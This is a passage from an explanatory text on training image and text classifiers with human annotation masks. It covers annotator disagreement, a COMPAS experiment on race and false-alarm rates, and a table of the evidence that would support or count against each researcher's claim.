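The aligned networks did better on noisy images, but the aligned CLIP lost more accuracy to noise than the ordinary one did. Noise also leaves the link between background and label intact, so we can learn little about shortcuts from these results.

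### Whose judgment?

People do not always agree on what is relevant. Ross and colleagues trained a network to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. They found it intuitive that the network linked "church" to Christianity, but not that it linked "13" to Christianity, and they called its link between "freedom" and atheism debatable. One annotator might mark "freedom" as irrelevant and another might not, and the loss would enforce either choice.

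The correlation of 0.66 between groups of ClickMe players shows similar disagreement, and two individual players would probably agree even less than two group averages. The clicks also don't purely reflect human judgment, because players were helping a neural network recognize the picture and may have learned to click on whatever helped it.

Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that which reasons count as right depends entirely on the practitioner, and that biased explanations will produce a biased model. Chen and colleagues warn that if annotators mark buttons on phone screens, a model trained on their boxes may work less well for people whose language or accessibility settings differ from those in the training data. They also warn that a high overlap with the masks can create unwarranted confidence.

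These problems are worse when human judgments prescribe what a model may use, because training then penalizes the model, or fails to reward it, for using relevant evidence that the annotators left out. They are a reason to treat masks as fallible, as Ross and colleagues did by choosing a soft penalty. When no mask is available, they propose training several models and having experts choose among them, so that the experts see what the data support before judging it.

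### Race in predictions of reoffending

Rieger and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, described earlier, tests the widely shared judgment that a model should not use race to decide who goes to prison. The table gives averages over five runs. The middle columns show how often each network recommended prison for people who did not reoffend.

| Network | Accuracy | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
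|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.8% | 47% | 22% | 25 points |
| Race hidden | 68.5% | 44% | 23% | 21 points |
| Trained to give race more weight | 68.8% | 39% | 20% | 19 points |

Hiding race left most of the gap because the other features still differed between the groups. Suppose police record two more arrests for a black defendant than for a white defendant who behaved in the same way. A model given only the arrests will overestimate the black defendant's risk, while a model also given race can subtract the extra two. Forbidding a feature can therefore prevent a model from correcting for bias in the others.

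The evidence for the opposite remedy, giving race more weight, is weaker. It lowered both false-alarm rates, but the gap between them was only two points smaller than with race hidden, and the rate for black defendants varied by two to four points between runs. That rate was 1.95 times the rate for white defendants, slightly more than the 1.91 times with race hidden. Since accuracy hardly changed while false alarms fell, the network probably also missed more people who reoffended.

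Better data could show how large these effects are, but not which network a court should use. Someone who believes a court must never treat two otherwise identical defendants differently because of race would reject the last network whatever its error rates, but a person who thinks those who will not reoffend should face the same risk of prison in both groups could accept it.

### What evidence would each side accept?

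Most of the researchers here defend limited claims, many of which are compatible with each other. The table lists results that would count for or against each claim.

| Claim | Defended by | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts should be able to discourage features they know to be misleading | Ross and colleagues, Rieger and colleagues | Higher accuracy where the feature no longer predicts the label | The feature still predicts the label in use, or the mask also removes needed evidence |
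| Models should recognize objects more as people do | Fel and colleagues | Better results on shifted data than with shuffled maps | Equal gains from shuffled maps, or lower accuracy in new settings |
| Models that are robust and interpretable need human priors | Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary training keeps producing models that rely on invisible features | Ordinary training produces robust models whose explanations are clear and faithful |
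| Inscrutable features may be worth using if they are not artifacts | Buckner | They hold up across methods and settings, or allow successful interventions | They depend on one architecture or one way of recording the data |

The demand that a model use evidence people can defend is harder to test. Experiments can measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy and whether people who receive understandable reasons catch more mistakes. Even with those results, a patient might prefer a more accurate diagnosis without reasons, while a defendant might accept a less accurate procedure so that they can challenge it.
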